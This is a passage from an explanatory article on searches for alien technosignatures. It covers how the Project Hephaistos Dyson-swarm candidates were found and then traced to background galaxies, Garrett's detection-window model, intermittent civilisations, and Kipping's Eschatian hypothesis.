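| Step | Stars left |
|---|---|
| In all three catalogues | About 5 million |
| Detected by WISE at both 12 and 22 micrometres | About 320,000 |
| Typically within about 20% of a model's brightness | 11,243 |
| Outside dusty nebulae, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
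| No sign of youth, variability or an unreliable distance | 5,137 |
| Clear signal at both long wavelengths | 368 |
| No visible problem in the images | 7 |

In the last step, Suazo and colleagues rejected 328 stars because their light blended with that of a neighbouring object. This was sensible, but they would also have rejected a real swarm beside another infrared source.

The seven remaining candidates, labelled A to G, are all M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, and lie between 470 and 900 light years away. The best-fitting swarms would capture between 3% and 16% of the stars' light and have temperatures between 100 and 275 kelvin. A thin disc of warm dust would fit the measurements equally well, because the same equations describe a partial swarm and such a disc. But astronomers had rarely seen so much dust around an M dwarf, and only around those that showed signs of youth.

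### What lay behind the candidates

WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at a wavelength of 12 micrometres, and less than about 12 arcseconds apart at 22 micrometres. An arcsecond is roughly 1/1,800 of the full Moon's width. A faint red star and a dusty galaxy far behind it could therefore look like a single star with an infrared excess.

Within weeks, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources within 5 arcseconds of candidates A, B and G. M dwarfs rarely emit detectable radio waves, so the sources suggested that galaxies lay behind these stars. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) then showed that the source near G is the active centre of a distant galaxy, and reported that no radio emission was detected from the star itself.

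Three papers followed in July 2026. In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three similar stars, H, I and J, and found that all ten are ordinary adult M dwarfs, which made the dusty disc of a young star an unlikely explanation. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked whether the infrared light came from exactly the same position as the star. They found strong evidence of background objects for B and C, but no obvious sign of one for D, E, F or I.

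Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used much sharper images from the James Webb Space Telescope to show that the excess infrared light attributed to D and E came from a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At 15 micrometres, the star supplied only about 2% of the light in D and 10% in E, and neither star showed any excess of its own. A swarm at the temperature fitted to D would orbit no farther from its star than Earth does from the Sun, and would look less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide from Earth. At the star's distance from us, the light from D's galaxy would be coming from a point more than 200 times as far from the star as Earth is from the Sun.

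| Candidate | Evidence by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| D and E | Webb images show a galaxy beside each star |
| G | Radio images show the active centre of a distant galaxy, which also supplies most of the longer-wavelength infrared light |
| B and C | Older images and radio data give strong evidence of a background object |
| A | A nearby radio source suggests a background galaxy |
| H and J | Slight signs of a background object |
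| F and I | No obvious sign of a background object in older data |

D and E had also shown no obvious sign of a background object in older data, so F and I are weak candidates until a sharper telescope observes them.

In 2024, Suazo and colleagues considered background galaxies but thought they could explain only a few candidates. They estimated that about one star in 80,000 has a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate only to stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths, which gives a few accidental alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of these stars may have been detected only because a galaxy made them look brighter. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments, although later steps in the search would have removed many of them.

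The right number depends on how common very red, dusty galaxies are. Explaining all seven original candidates would require about 16 times as many of these galaxies as astronomers have counted, or nearly 200 times as many if every galaxy were within an arcsecond of its star. Existing counts include only brighter galaxies, and fainter ones are more common, so Zackrisson and colleagues think such galaxies could explain all seven. This is not yet statistically proven, but there is no statistical reason to prefer swarms.

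### What the null results leave open

The galaxy survey rules out civilisations that turn nearly all of a galaxy's starlight into warm waste heat, at least in the galaxies it covered. For single stars, the limit depends on a Dyson swarm's distance, temperature and completeness. In 2022, an earlier Project Hephaistos study of more than 100 million stars found that, in the best case, at most about one in 100,000 could have a Dyson swarm of the kind it looked for, and the true number could be zero.

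Both kinds of search would miss almost every civilisation that uses energy on a planetary scale. A civilisation that captured 10% of the light of a star like the Sun would have two trillion times as much power as humanity uses. That is more than 200 million times as much as it would get from all the sunlight reaching an Earth-like planet.

Very cold waste heat would also go undetected. A swarm at 30 kelvin would be brightest at about 97 micrometres, far beyond the longest wavelength WISE could detect. It would also need far more material than a warm swarm. If such a swarm captured part of a star's light, the star would look too faint for its type and distance. If it captured all the light, Gaia would not have detected the star, so the 2024 search would not have included it.

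Under the balance equation, a civilisation could also produce less waste heat than its energy use suggests by storing energy or sending it away as radio signals or laser light. But it would have to store or send away most of the energy it captured to change the result much.

### Garrett's detection window

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett thinks we may be missing civilisations because their technology changes too quickly. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, he gives a civilisation a technological level, *K*, that grows exponentially at a yearly rate *α*. Our instruments can detect it only between a lowest level, *K*ₘᵢₙ, and a highest level, *K*ₘₐₓ. Below this range its signals are too weak, and above it the civilisation uses methods we do not know how to look for. The time it spends in the range is

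window = ln(*K*ₘₐₓ / *K*ₘᵢₙ) / *α*

Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a million-fold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. That takes about 20 doublings, so the window lasts about 20 times as long as one doubling. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, gives these estimates:

| Kind of growth | Time for technology to double | *α* per year | Detection window |
|---|---|---|---|
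| Slow, as before industry | 100 years | 0.007 | 2,000 years |
| Moderate, as in the late twentieth century | 25 years | 0.03 | 500 years |
| Rapid, as in the early age of AI | 5 years | 0.14 | 100 years |
| Driven by machines | Less than a year | 1 or more | Less than 20 years |

The assumed million-fold range matters much less than the growth rate. Raising it to 10¹⁵ would make each window only two and a half times as long. Using optimistic guesses about how often life and technology arise, Garrett estimates that the Galaxy has about one detectable civilisation for every hundred years the window lasts. That would mean about 20 if growth is slow, and usually none if machines drive it.

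The history of radio on Earth provides some support for the idea that a civilisation can become harder to detect even as it uses more energy. From about 1930 to 1990, a few powerful transmitters dominated our radio emissions, sending the kind of narrow-band signals that most searches still look for. Since then, billions of weaker digital devices have spread their signals over many frequencies. An alien astronomer looking for a 1960s television station would now have more trouble finding us, though we use far more energy than we did then.

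The difficulty is that "technological level" has no unit. Garrett takes two of his doubling times from Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how quickly human knowledge grew, and bases the rapid one on progress in AI and computing. But telescopes detect power, heat or chemicals, none of which has to grow as fast as knowledge. If *K* stood for energy use growing at 2% a year, a million-fold increase would take about 700 years, and the civilisation's waste heat would become easier to detect throughout that time.

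The model also assumes that growth continues. A civilisation whose technology levelled off within the detectable range would stay detectable for as long as it lasted. Garrett accepts that plateaus would lengthen the window, that old equipment may stay in use and that a civilisation might leave a beacon running for thousands of years. He also grants that Dyson swarms could last for millions of years and give off heat whatever technology their builders used.

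Rapid progress explains missing radio signals better than it explains missing Dyson swarms. A civilisation could replace its radios within a decade, but it would still give off waste heat if it used the power of a star. To explain the infrared results, the model needs an extra assumption, such as that advanced civilisations use little energy or radiate it at very low temperatures.

### Signals that come and go

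Repeated collapse also shortens the time during which a civilisation is detectable. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco and colleagues model this by multiplying a given period by the duty cycle, the share of that period during which a civilisation is active. Their lowest duty cycle, 0.38, leaves 380 detectable years out of 1,000, whereas Garrett's machine-driven growth leaves fewer than 20. Repeated collapse therefore explains much less of the silence than a detectable period that ends permanently.

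Some signs of technology also outlast the civilisation that made them. Nitrogen dioxide from burning fuel disappears from the air within days, but CFC-11, a gas once common in refrigerators, lasts about 55 years. In the Ouroboros scenario, which has a duty cycle of 0.87, nitrogen dioxide would be detectable for about 870 years in every thousand and CFC-11 for about 925. A Dyson swarm might remain detectable through every collapse if its collectors stayed in orbit without maintenance.

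Blanco and colleagues also cite work by Balbi and Grimaldi, who found that if long-lasting signs of technology are much rarer than brief ones, the first one we detect will probably have lasted less than a century. This applies to signs that take a lot of energy to produce.

### An unusually loud first discovery

*The Eschatian Hypothesis* (Kipping, 2025) proposes that the first civilisation we detect will probably be unusually "loud", meaning that its signal is exceptionally strong. It may also be unstable or close to its end. Kipping calculates that if such civilisations are loud for only a millionth of their lifetimes, they must release at least about 1% of their total observable energy in that time to outnumber quiet ones among our discoveries.

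Geometry gives the same figure. Releasing 1% of the energy in a millionth of the time makes the civilisation 10,000 times as bright as its average. Because brightness falls with the square of the distance, we could see it 100 times as far away. A sphere 100 times as wide has a million times the volume, which exactly offsets how briefly the civilisation is that bright.

This assumes that civilisations are spread evenly in all directions. Over long distances in the Milky Way's thin disc, seeing 100 times as far would bring only about 10,000 times as many stars into range, too few to make up for such a short loud phase. Kipping's result therefore applies best to civilisations that are close compared with the thickness of the disc, or to surveys of many galaxies.

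According to *SETI in 2020* (2021), Kipping and colleagues had earlier argued that first contact would be with a species much older than ours, even if most technological species do not last long. The two ideas are compatible. Long-lived civilisations are easier to detect because they exist for longer, and loud ones because we can see them from farther away. An old civilisation might also be loud only near the end of its existence.

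If Kipping is right, the first civilisation we discover would be a poor guide to how most civilisations use their resources. We might happen to see one using up its remaining supplies in a crisis and miss thousands of others that live sustainably.

### What each assumption predicts

The table compares what astronomers should see under different assumptions about resources if advanced civilisations exist and are common enough to find.

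| Assumption | What we should see | Result so far | Search that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand grows until a civilisation uses its whole galaxy | Galaxies that are faint in visible light and bright in the infrared | None above 85% in about 100,000 galaxies | More sensitive surveys, especially of elliptical galaxies |
| Demand grows until a civilisation uses much of its star's light, then stops | Warm infrared from single stars | No confirmed swarm | Infrared surveys sharp enough to separate stars from background galaxies |
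| A few civilisations expand beyond their galaxies | Changed galaxies very far away, with none nearby | No sign nearby, as predicted | Surveys of very distant galaxies |
| Wants level off at a planetary scale | Industrial gases, city lights or solar panels, but no infrared excess from the star | Hardly tested | Telescopes that study Earth-like planets |
| A civilisation uses a star's power at very low temperatures | Stars that look too faint and glow in the far infrared | Hardly tested | Far-infrared surveys combined with accurate distances |
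| Shortages cause repeated collapse | Signals that stop and return, lasting pollution or abandoned structures | Hardly tested | Repeated observations of the same planets and stars |
| A civilisation uses up its supplies in a final burst | A rare, bright and brief event | No confirmed case | Continuous surveys of large parts of the sky |

Infrared surveys can best distinguish civilisations that want a star's whole output from those that do not. Zackrisson and colleagues suggest comparing the positions of a star's visible and infrared light early in the selection. This would remove some background galaxies but not all, because the comparison did not clearly flag candidate D. PRIMA, a space telescope proposed for the 2030s, might survey about a quarter of the sky at wavelengths that include 24 to 45 micrometres. Objects at about 64 kelvin are brightest at 45 micrometres, so PRIMA could look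 for colder swarms than WISE could.

Planets are a better place to look for civilisations with modest wants. The observing plan in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* starts with the Habitable Worlds Observatory and follows up with radio telescopes. LIFE, a proposed group of space telescopes, could then look for industrial gases in the mid-infrared. In two of the paper's ten scenarios, the planet would still look natural, and seeing large structures on its surface might require a telescope that uses the Sun's gravity as a lens.

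Signs of technology on several planets, combined with low energy use, would suggest a mature civilisation that could have used much more energy and did not. A single polluted planet with no infrared excess around its star would be weaker evidence that a civilisation had stopped wanting more energy. Earth already fits that description, so the civilisation might just be young.

The Habitable Worlds Observatory aims to image at least 25 potentially habitable planets. If it could recognise industrial pollution on all 25 and found none, the result would imply with 95% confidence that at most about 11% of such planets have it.
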